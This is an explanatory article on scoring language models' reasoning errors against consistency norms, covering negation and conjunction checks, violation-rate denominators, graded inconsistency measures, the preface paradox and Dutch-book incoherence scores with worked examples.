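# Scoring reasoning errors in AI models against ideal consistency norms

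## What a consistency score measures

A consistency score measures how far a language model's answers depart from consistency norms, which are rules that relate several answers to one another. One such norm is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one. Evaluators usually grade a model against a list of right answers, but they can compute a consistency score without knowing any of them.

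Suppose an evaluator asks a model how likely a certain party is to win the next election, and the model answers 60%. In a separate conversation, where the model can't see the first, the evaluator asks how likely the party is not to win, and the model again answers 60%. The two answers should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, and perhaps both are. Even without knowing the correct probability, the evaluator can tell that the combined error is at least 20 percentage points. For example, if the correct probability of a win is 60%, the second answer is 20 points too high, and if it is 50%, each answer is 10 points too high.

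Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this observation into a general method. The evaluator finds questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation, then looks for cases where the model's answers break it. For instance, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A single violation proves that the model made an error, but passing many checks proves very little about untested questions.

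A consistency score is useful because it works where no answer key exists. Forecasts are the clearest example. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues published 3,000 checks on events that resolve in 2028 in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Nobody can grade those forecasts for accuracy until then, and questions about past events are an imperfect substitute because the model may have seen the outcomes in its training data. Value judgements have no answer key because people disagree about the right decision even when they agree on the facts. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, to make bail decisions, and found cases where adding crimes to a suspect's record improved the suspect's chances. People can see that something has gone wrong there without agreeing on what a fair bail policy is.

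Consistency can also be scored on tasks that humans can't check. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far above human level, so no human can reliably mark its evaluations. But even a beginner can see that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights gives an equivalent position. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 such boards. On the engine's scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The large errors were rare, but the researchers could find them without a stronger chess player.

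### Three families of norms

Logical norms concern which statements can be true together. A model breaks one if it describes a museum as open on Mondays in one conversation and closed every Monday in another. Probabilistic norms concern the probabilities assigned to uncertain events. For example, rain and wind tomorrow cannot be more likely than rain tomorrow. Preference norms concern choices. One of them, transitivity, is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice.

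The norms that researchers use can be very simple. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used the rule that two different answers to the same mathematics problem or factual question cannot both be true. For judgements about which of two chatbot replies was more helpful, it used the rule that preferring A to B contradicts preferring B to A.

The families overlap. For example, complete confidence in both a statement and its negation is a logical contradiction and also a probabilistic error, because the two probabilities sum to two instead of one. A model can also pass the probabilistic and preference tests separately but fail to combine its beliefs and preferences consistently when it chooses under uncertainty. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) treats this as a separate test of whether one set of probabilities and one scale of how much each outcome is worth can together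 explain all of the model's choices.

Logic dates from antiquity and probability theory from the seventeenth century, but the claim that a single agent's beliefs and choices ought to fit such rules rests largely on twentieth-century theorems. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if it is not open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at those probabilities that guarantees a loss to the person who stated them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage in 1954, showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Andrews concludes from such "if and only if" theorems that if a model's answers pass the full test, no further test of the same answers can find an inconsistency.

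Psychologists used these ideals to diagnose human error long before language models existed. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda to fit the stereotype of a feminist. People then judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Researchers still dispute whether such answers show irrationality, but they have applied the diagnostic method to models almost unchanged. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes adding the probabilities a model assigns to an event and its opposite, subtracting one, and looking for departures from zero. The paper also repeats a warning from psychology that a bad result may reflect the phrasing of the question or the method of testing rather than a missing ability.

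In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a questionnaire about how likely Donald Trump or Joe Biden was to win particular states in the 2020 US presidential election. Other researchers had given it to people shortly before the election. The sum of the two candidates' probabilities in a state differed from one by an average of 0.248 for the 553 human participants and 0.00004 for GPT-5. GPT-5's near-perfect result was partly due to the set-up, because the researchers kept the last seven questions and answers visible to the model. The six single-state questions came first, so GPT-5 could always see its answer about one candidate when answering about the other. It did less well on combined events, rating a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts in 18.8% of judgements, compared with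 58.5% for the human participants.

### From a norm to a number

To produce any consistency score, an evaluator chooses a norm, generates related questions, elicits the model's answers, measures the violations, and combines them into one number. Each step requires a choice, and some of these choices change the score as much as switching models would.

A consistency score depends on which norm it tests. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of prose, with ten related questions about each of 160 texts. Exactly one of three labels applied to each text. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to one, but were off by 0.064 on average. Its probabilities for the three labels should also sum to one, but were off by 0.141, so testing negation alone would have revealed less than half of that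 error. Easy norms also become less informative as models improve. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that seven recent models, most of them frontier systems, passed almost all simple sum-to-one checks. They failed when the answer depended on something they had to infer, such as whether a news source was careful, judging by its record. The norm in that case is that the direct answer should equal the average of the answers for a careful and a careless source, weighted by how likely each is.

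The questions must be related in the way the norm assumes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ensured this by dividing a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asking about all 14 events that one can build from them. Paleka and colleagues wanted questions about world affairs, so they had a language model write the negations and combinations, and then had a model reject any supposed negation that was not one. They also filtered out absurd pairings, such as the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. The questions must also be hard enough, because answers near 0% or 100% satisfy many norms trivially. Potash therefore kept only items whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Andrews and Sarkar's measure can only stay the same or rise as the evaluator adds events, so its scores from lists of different events are not directly comparable.

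Elicitation is how the evaluator gets answers from the model, including the wording, order, context and answer format. Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a fresh session to imitate separate users who ask related things. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Even the method of reading off a probability affects the result. Li and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B twice on the same pairs of statements and their negations, whose probabilities should sum to one. When they used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as the first word of its reply, the sums were off by 0.293 on average and mostly too low. When they asked the model to write out a probability, the sums were off by 0.122 on average and tended to be too high.

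A consistency score can record whether a violation occurred or how large it was. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a Dutch book exists, because a bettor could multiply the stakes to make the profit as large as desired. Paleka and colleagues object that this treats trivial variations as failures. An election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful. Their measure grows smoothly with the inconsistency, and a pair of forecasts fails only if the violation is at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, though they concede that they had to choose some threshold.

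The size of a violation depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, then gives 99% to another event and 21% to its opposite. Both pairs sum to 120%, so both violations are 0.2 on the ordinary probability scale. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), the first violation is 0.81 (the gap between 60% and the 40% implied by the opposite) and the second is 3.27 (the gap between 99% and 79%). Log-odds suit an evaluator who worries about near-certainties, since a move from 1% to 2% doubles a risk, while the ordinary scale suits one who treats a percentage point the same wherever it falls.

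The method of combining violations into a score can change which model ranks as more consistent. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 19.0% of Jev's negation pairs violated the norm by more than 0.1, against 11.9% for the written probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen is more consistent by that count but less consistent by average violation size, 0.122 against Jev's 0.064, because its violations were rarer but much larger. Combining violations of different norms is also difficult, because violations of the negation and conjunction norms have no obvious common unit. Paleka and colleagues convert each violation into the profit that a bettor could guarantee from it and add up the profits. Andrews and Sarkar instead compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from all the answers at once.

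### Consistency, accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how well a model's answers agree with the facts. Calibration is how well its stated confidence matches observed frequency, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should come true. Consistency is how well its answers agree with one another. An invented case shows how far these three properties can diverge. It rains on fifty of a hundred days, and each morning three forecasters answer two questions. The last column gives the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), so lower is more accurate.

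| Forecaster | "Will it rain?" | "Will it stay dry?" | Consistent | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | 100% every day | 0% every day | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| Noncommittal | 50% every day | 50% every day | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| Divided | 70% on fifty days (35 wet), 30% on the rest (15 wet) | 50% every day | No | Yes | 0.23 |

Andrews and Sarkar describe a case like the dogmatic forecaster's, noting that someone certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150% is perfectly coherent. Li and colleagues describe one like the noncommittal forecaster's, observing that a system that gave each of three labels a probability of 1/3 would satisfy every norm in their battery and convey nothing about the text. The divided forecaster has learned something about the weather but uses it for only one of the two questions. Its probabilities sum to 120% on half of the days and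 80% on the other half, so a consistency score alone would rank it last, even though it is the most accurate of the three. The low ranking would still reflect a real fault, because the forecaster's Brier score would fall to 0.21 if it gave matching answers of 30% and 70% to the second question.

Real systems can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested a small open model called Laya on sorting requests to a voice assistant into 60 specific types, either directly or through 18 broad categories. Using the broad categories raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, but it also widened the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.046 to 0.124.

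A good consistency score can be a by-product of bad calibration. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a Qwen model on two-step questions. The norm was that the model's confidence in the whole answer should not exceed its confidence in the second step alone, once it has the answer to the first. The model broke this norm on only 4.9% of questions when confidence was measured by its own ratings of its answers, but on 31.0% when confidence was measured by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. Yet the self-ratings were worse calibrated, with an error of at least 0.700 against 0.251. Nearly all of them were so close to 100% that there was almost no room for a violation.

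## Scoring contradictions in yes-or-no answers and inferences

The simplest consistency scores need only yes-or-no answers. An evaluator asks a model whether several related statements are true, then checks the answers against four basic norms:

- **Paraphrase:** different wordings of one statement should get the same answer.
- **Negation:** a statement and its negation should get opposite answers.
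- **Implication:** a model that accepts a statement should accept whatever follows from it. If it accepts that a poodle is a dog and that dogs are animals, it should accept that a poodle is an animal.
- **Conjunction:** a model should accept "p and q" exactly when it accepts p and also accepts q.

Models have broken even the negation norm. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

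Negation is hard to test, partly because "no" is an ambiguous reply to a question like "Is the shop not open?" *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares several ways of negating the same question. "Is it not correct that...?" can make a model more likely to agree, while "Is it false that...?" is more neutral. The word "not" can also have more than one legitimate meaning. "There is no evidence that the train runs" counts as "the train does not run" under one convention but not under another. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models follow the convention the evaluator specifies.

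### Violation rates and their denominators

Researchers were scoring contradictions before chatbots were common. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations in different words. A model had to fill the gap in both "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___", and its score was the share of such pairs it filled with the same answer. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, scored 61.1%. It was more consistent on facts it got right under at least one wording (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%). A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

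Paraphrase pairs are easy to count because every pair is a test. Implications are not, since "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" tests a model only if the model accepts that X is a dog. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, therefore used this violation rate:

violation rate = violated constraints / applicable constraints

A constraint applies if the model accepts its "if" part, and the model violates it by rejecting its "then" part. The consistency score is one minus the violation rate.

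The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 implications. The first model accepts the "if" part of 20 and violates 5 of those, while the second accepts the "if" part of 50 and violates 10. The first model's violation rate is higher when the evaluator divides by applicable constraints (25% against 20%) but lower when the evaluator divides by all constraints (5% against 10%). A model that rejects every statement has no applicable constraints, so it can't violate any.

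A consistency score also depends on the mix of constraints. Kassner and colleagues collected 1,836 implications and 776 exclusions, such as "if X is a dog, then X is not a bird". They tested Macaw, a question-answering model, on statements about 85 animals and plants, and its answers were 72.5% consistent. If each constraint counted once, a model that said yes to everything would score almost as high, at 70%, because it would satisfy all of the implications and violate all of the exclusions. Macaw did say yes too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but it also accepted false ones such as "A poodle is a bathroom", and only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

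### Recent tests

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) tested models on negated claims and on compound claims, which join statements with "and" or "or". A consistent model's answer about a compound claim matches the answer that follows from its own judgements of the parts. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the models' answers were often logically inconsistent. Here too, a model can score perfectly on compound claims by answering "true" to everything, however inaccurate it is, though it would fail a negation test.

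Newer models do well on single questions but still make errors on equivalent versions of them. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions. In one family, the first question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The other four change the logical form or the grammar. One replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and another asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet". A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly.

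The table compares three ways of scoring the same answers. The middle column pools Gu and Chen's results for each type of rewording. Each pair consists of the original question and one reworded version, and it passes if the model answers both correctly.

| Model | Original questions correct | Pairs passed | Families passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 88.4% | 60.3% |
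| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 93.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 94.4% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 98.5% | 96.9% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini failed about 12% of pairs but 40% of families. Most of the failed families contained just one wrong answer out of five, so the family score makes the errors look more widespread than they were. The error rate also varied by type of pair. The model passed 98.7% of the pairs that only changed from active to passive, but 72.4% of the contrapositive pairs.

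Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini much more than it helped GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's family score stayed the same because two large changes cancelled out. Its score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20% because it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions.

Gu and Chen's score mixes consistency with accuracy, since a model that gave the same wrong answer to every equivalent question would fail. This made little difference for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. It failed 40 "all" and "some" families and could have answered "Cannot be determined" to every version in at most five of them, so at least 35 had inconsistent answers.

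Models also fail in open-ended answers. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" should not complete "The capital of France is not" the same way. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models on prompts with and without a negation, and the negation changed the answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Even GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, two commercial models from 2026, often gave the same answer to both prompts. Among the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the less likely it was to change it.

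A count of contradictions also depends on how the evaluator reads the answers. Li and colleagues counted any probability above 50% as a yes. When they used Qwen3.8-27B's first-word probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in 4. When they used its written probabilities, it rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47.

### Degrees of inconsistency

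A violation rate depends on which constraints the evaluator chose to list. A test for consistency in classical logic covers every statement a model accepts, but it has only two possible results. The statements are consistent if they could all be true together, and inconsistent otherwise.

Classical logic has no degrees of inconsistency, because every statement follows from a contradiction. By this standard, one contradiction among a million answers is as bad as a million contradictions. Suppose a model accepts both "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open". From the first statement, it follows that either the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese. But the second statement says the shop is not open, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same argument works for any other conclusion.

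That verdict doesn't help people who maintain large databases. Elazar and colleagues point to earlier work on measuring how inconsistent a database is. One measure counts minimal inconsistent subsets, groups of statements that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. Another is the smallest number of statements that must be retracted to make the rest consistent.

The two measures can disagree about which of two sets is worse. Suppose a model accepts these seven statements, where A is "a pine is a vertebrate" and B, C and D are "a pine has a spine", "a pine has blood" and "a pine has a brain":

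{A, A implies B, A implies C, A implies D, not B, not C, not D}

The three minimal inconsistent subsets are {A, A implies B, not B}, {A, A implies C, not C} and {A, A implies D, not D}. All three contain A, the claim that a pine is a vertebrate, so retracting A resolves every contradiction.

Suppose another model accepts {A, not A, B, not B}. This set has only two minimal inconsistent subsets, {A, not A} and {B, not B}. They share no statements, so the model has to retract two statements.

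| Measure | Seven statements about pines | Two contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Minimal inconsistent subsets | 3 | 2 |
| Fewest retractions | 1 | 2 |
| Subsets weighted by 1/size | 1 | 1 |

The pine set has more conflicts than the contradictory pairs but needs fewer retractions. The two sets have the same violation rate, because each violates every applicable constraint. A variant of the conflict count gives less weight to conflicts that involve more statements, on the grounds that a contradiction spread over many statements is less blatant. It also scores the two sets equally, with 3 × 1/3 = 1 for the pine set and 2 × 1/2 = 1 for the contradictory pairs.

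The best measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The number of minimal inconsistent subsets measures how many separate conflicts a user might run into. The smallest number of retractions that restores consistency is a lower bound on the number of false answers. True statements never contradict one another, so retracting every false answer always leaves a consistent set. An evaluator who wants to prove that a model made errors, but has no answer key, should therefore use the smallest number of retractions.

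Neither measure shows which answers are false. Kassner and colleagues tried to identify them with a program that reversed some of Macaw's answers to resolve the conflicts. The program minimised a total penalty for broken constraints and reversed answers, with a larger penalty for reversing more confident answers. Macaw had accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The program rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree. Consistency rose to about 95%, and accuracy rose from 69.3 to 85.8 on the F1 scale, which penalises both accepting false statements and rejecting true ones. But the program also reversed Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because several weak clues, such as that rats have tails and catch mice, outweighed the rule that a rat is not a feline.

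*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) applied graded scores to newer models. It asked them about simple relations among 11 to 51 objects, such as the order of points on a line. A model contradicts itself if it puts A before B, B before C and C before A. No model was fully consistent, although larger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini did better than small ones. Two ways of calculating the degree of inconsistency gave positively correlated results. Both could recover the correct answers, but only when errors were few.

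### Which mistakes a model makes

An error count doesn't distinguish random slips from predictable fallacies. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) separated them using the erotetic, or question-based, theory of reasoning from psychology. According to the theory, people treat a set of alternatives as a question and new information as a clue to the answer. This is efficient, but it can lead them to discard an alternative too early.

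In one example about a card game, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king even if the second alternative is the true one. But the king matches the first alternative, and in an earlier experiment 60% of people said that Mary must have an ace.

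Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in unfamiliar scenes, such as an alchemist's laboratory, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. Software then checked whether each conclusion was logically valid and, if not, whether the theory predicts it. The fallacy rate was the share of wrong answers that were predicted fallacies.

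Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better reply, tended to have higher fallacy rates (rank correlation 0.360, p = 0.0265). Overall correctness averaged 40.6% and had almost no correlation with the rating (−0.04).

The researchers' result concerns the make-up of the models' errors and doesn't show that stronger models commit more fallacies. They found no significant relationship between a model's rating and the share of all its answers that were fallacies. They also saw no progress in correctness, but they chose problems that people tend to get wrong, used models from 2025 or earlier, and allowed reasoning models only 2,400 tokens (word fragments) of thinking.

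Classifying errors helps an evaluator decide what to do about them. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer should remove many random slips, but the model is likely to repeat errors that come from a systematic fallacy. Human reviewers may also miss these errors, since people find the same wrong answers tempting. Psychologists dispute whether every such answer is irrational, but it is useful to be able to predict them either way.

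The theory also suggests a test that needs no answer key. The order of the premises makes no logical difference, but it affects which alternative people discard. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order, 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's became correct answers. The effect was statistically significant for most of the 38 models.

### The preface paradox

All these scores count inconsistency as a fault. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a case in which it seems reasonable. An author has checked and believes every claim in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes, so the author's beliefs cannot all be true.

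Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims and the author is rightly 99% confident in each. On average, ten will be false. The probability that all are true is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. So the author has excellent reason to believe each claim, and even better reason to believe that at least one is false.

The author is barely inconsistent by the graded measures. The only minimal inconsistent subset of the 1,001 beliefs is the whole set, so retracting any single belief would make the rest consistent. However, the author has no good reason to retract any particular one.

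One reply, from Henry Kyburg, is to accept the inconsistency and deny that someone who believes each of several claims must also believe all of them together. But ordinary arguments combine premises all the time, so anyone who defends this reply has to explain when it is safe to do so.

Others hold that the author doesn't fully believe the claims and only thinks each one very likely. This keeps consistency as a norm, but if 99% confidence is not enough for belief, people believe very little. A related reply is to replace yes-or-no belief with probabilities, which can consistently be 99% for each claim and nearly zero for all of them being true.

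Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson proposed a weaker norm in 2015. Roughly, a set of beliefs is acceptable if some assignment of probabilities makes every belief more likely true than false. The author's beliefs meet this norm. A set containing both a statement and its negation violates it, because two probabilities that sum to 100% cannot both exceed 50%.

The paradox excuses only some of the contradictions that evaluators find in models. When several statements cannot all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 100%. If a model says yes only when it is at least 99% confident, each statement contributes at most 1%, so an inconsistency is excusable only if it involves at least 100 statements. The tests above mostly use far smaller groups.

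A model that has to answer yes or no may answer yes to any claim it considers more than 50% likely. Suppose it gives two independent claims, p and q, a 60% chance each. The chance that both are true is only 36%, so the model should answer yes to p, yes to q and no to "p and q". These answers violate the conjunction norm, although nothing is wrong with the model's judgement. Before counting them as errors, an evaluator needs to know how confident the model was in each claim.

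## Scoring probabilities by the betting loss they permit

When a model gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, an evaluator doesn't have to guess how confident the model must be to say yes. But probabilities must satisfy many norms at once, and a set of answers can pass every check on pairs of events yet fit no probability distribution. Betting provides a single test for the whole set.

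### De Finetti's theorem

The test treats each stated probability as a price. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6, a bettor can buy tickets from the forecaster or sell tickets to them at 0.60 each. Each ticket pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A bettor who buys S tickets gains S − 0.6S if the event happens and loses 0.6S if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls S the stake, because it is the total amount the two sides put at risk. A negative stake means the bettor sells.

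The earlier model gives a party a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. A bettor sells it a ticket on each outcome for 0.60 and collects 1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.20 whatever happens. If both probabilities were 40%, the bettor would buy both tickets from the model for 0.80 and collect 1.

Both sets of bets are Dutch books. *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937) sets out the theorem that a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent.

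To put this in symbols, let E₁, …, Eₙ be the events and p₁, …, pₙ their stated probabilities. Let ω₁, …, ωₘ be the finest outcomes, meaning the different ways that all the events could turn out together. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event Eᵢ happens in outcome ωⱼ, and 0 if it doesn't. The stated probabilities are coherent if there are numbers π₁, …, πₘ, none negative and summing to one, such that

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ = pᵢ for every event i.

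A Dutch book is a list of stakes b₁, …, bₙ such that

Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) > 0 for every outcome j.

The theorem says that either the πs exist or the stakes do, but never both.

For one half of the proof, suppose the πs exist, and average the bettor's profit over the outcomes using the πs as weights. The average is Σᵢ bᵢ (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ − pᵢ), which is zero because every bracket is zero. A profit that averages zero can't be positive in every outcome, so there is no Dutch book.

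The other half uses geometry. Each set of n probabilities is a point in n-dimensional space, and the coherent points form a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to the most specific possible outcomes. In the election example, the shape is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model's answers, (0.6, 0.6), lie off it. A flat boundary can always separate such a shape from a point outside it, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

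A Dutch book guarantees a loss only if someone places the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that reversing every bet would turn the sure loss into a sure gain. An evaluator uses the loss only to measure how badly the probabilities conflict.

### The largest guaranteed profit

To measure the conflict, the evaluator looks for the Dutch book with the largest guaranteed loss. Larger stakes would raise this loss without limit, so *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) divides it by a measure of the size of the bets. Andrews and Sarkar control for bet size by capping the total stake at one.

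Their calculation for a stock's next-day return works as follows:

1. List the finest outcomes. The return can fall in one of four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, or 1 and above, measured in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns.
2. List the events and record which outcomes belong to each. Four ranges give 14 events: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples.
3. Choose a stake for each event, positive to buy and negative to sell.
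4. Add up the profit from all the bets in each outcome. The smallest of these totals is the guaranteed profit.
5. Find the stakes that make the guaranteed profit as large as possible, while their sizes add up to no more than one.

In symbols:

score = max over b with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

This can be written as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Two standard steps remove the minimum and the absolute values. A new variable t replaces the minimum, and the program maximises t while requiring the profit in every outcome to be at least t. Splitting each stake into a non-negative amount bought and a non-negative amount sold removes the absolute values.

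The score also has a meaning that doesn't involve betting. It equals the smallest possible value of the largest single adjustment needed to make the probabilities coherent:

score = min over π of maxᵢ |Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ − pᵢ|

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof that can be pictured as a game. The bettor chooses stakes, and an opponent chooses a probability for each outcome to minimize the bettor's expected profit. If the bettor moves first, the opponent does best by putting all the probability on the bettor's worst outcome, so the bettor gets exactly the guaranteed profit. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in games like this one.

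So we can let the opponent move first and choose a coherent set of probabilities for the events. The bettor's expected profit per unit staked on an event is then the gap between its coherent probability and its stated one, so the bettor puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap. The opponent therefore picks the coherent probabilities that make the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the score.

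In one especially incoherent set of answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The third figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bettor buys a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sells one on the wide range:

| Return | Bought: −1 to 0 | Bought: 0 to 1 | Sold: −1 to 1 | Total profit |
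|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | 0.0334 |
| −1 to 0 | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 |
| 1 and above | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | 0.0334 |

The three tickets have a total stake of three, so the profit per unit staked is 0.0334/3, or about 0.011. Changing the three probabilities by the same amount, up for each narrow range and down for the wide one, closes the gap of 0.0334. Any other way of closing it would move at least one of them further. The best Dutch book places no bets on the other 11 events.

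Correct probabilities are always coherent, so at least one of the model's answers must be wrong by at least the score. The score doesn't show which one. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves more generally that, for any single question whose answer logic doesn't settle, the model's stated probabilities never rule out that it is perfectly calibrated on that question and that all of the error lies in the others.

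### How the stake cap changes the ranking

An evaluator could limit each stake to one instead of limiting the sum of the stakes, and this can change which forecaster scores worse. Suppose forecaster A gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, while forecaster B gives 0.32 to each of four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. A's probabilities sum to 1.20 and B's to 1.28.

In the best Dutch book, the bookmaker sells the forecaster an equal number of tickets on every event. Selling one ticket on each event earns 0.20 from A and 0.28 from B. That takes two tickets for A and four for B, so if the total stake can't exceed one, the profit is 0.20/2 = 0.10 from A and 0.28/4 = 0.07 from B. A is therefore more incoherent than B when the cap applies to the total stake, but less incoherent when it applies to each bet.

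*Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) shows that the profit equals the largest single adjustment when the total stake is capped, as above, and the sum of all the adjustments when each stake is capped. A becomes coherent by moving two answers by 0.10 each, and B by moving four answers by 0.07 each.

The total-stake cap suits an evaluator who worries about the single worst answer, but it does not measure how widespread the problem is. A forecaster who gives 60% to both sides of ten unrelated elections gets the same score, 0.10, as one who does so for a single election and is coherent about the other nine. With a cap on each bet, the first forecaster scores 2.00 and the second 0.20. But this score also grows with the number of questions, so a long test can make small errors look serious.

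Schervish and colleagues also considered limiting the amount that each side could lose. When A buys a ticket for 0.60, A could lose 0.60 and the bettor could lose 0.40. Their approach gives these results for the two forecasters:

| Limited to one | Guaranteed profit from A | Guaranteed profit from B | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the stakes | 0.10 | 0.07 | A |
| Each stake | 0.20 | 0.28 | B |
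| Sum of what the forecaster could lose on each bet | 0.17 | 0.22 | B |
| Sum of what the bettor could lose on each bet | 0.25 | 0.10 | A |

In extreme cases, the limit on the bettor's losses does not keep the score finite. If a forecaster gives 100% to both an event and its opposite, a bettor who sells tickets on them for 1 each can't lose on either, so the stakes are unlimited and the score is infinite.

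A cap based on the forecaster's wealth gives a similar formula. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers forecasters whose current prediction differs from the average of the predictions they expect to make after learning more. It finds that if D is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event, a bettor can force a sure loss of at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's initial wealth. The third row of the table has the same form, with 0.20/1.20 for A and 0.28/1.28 for B.

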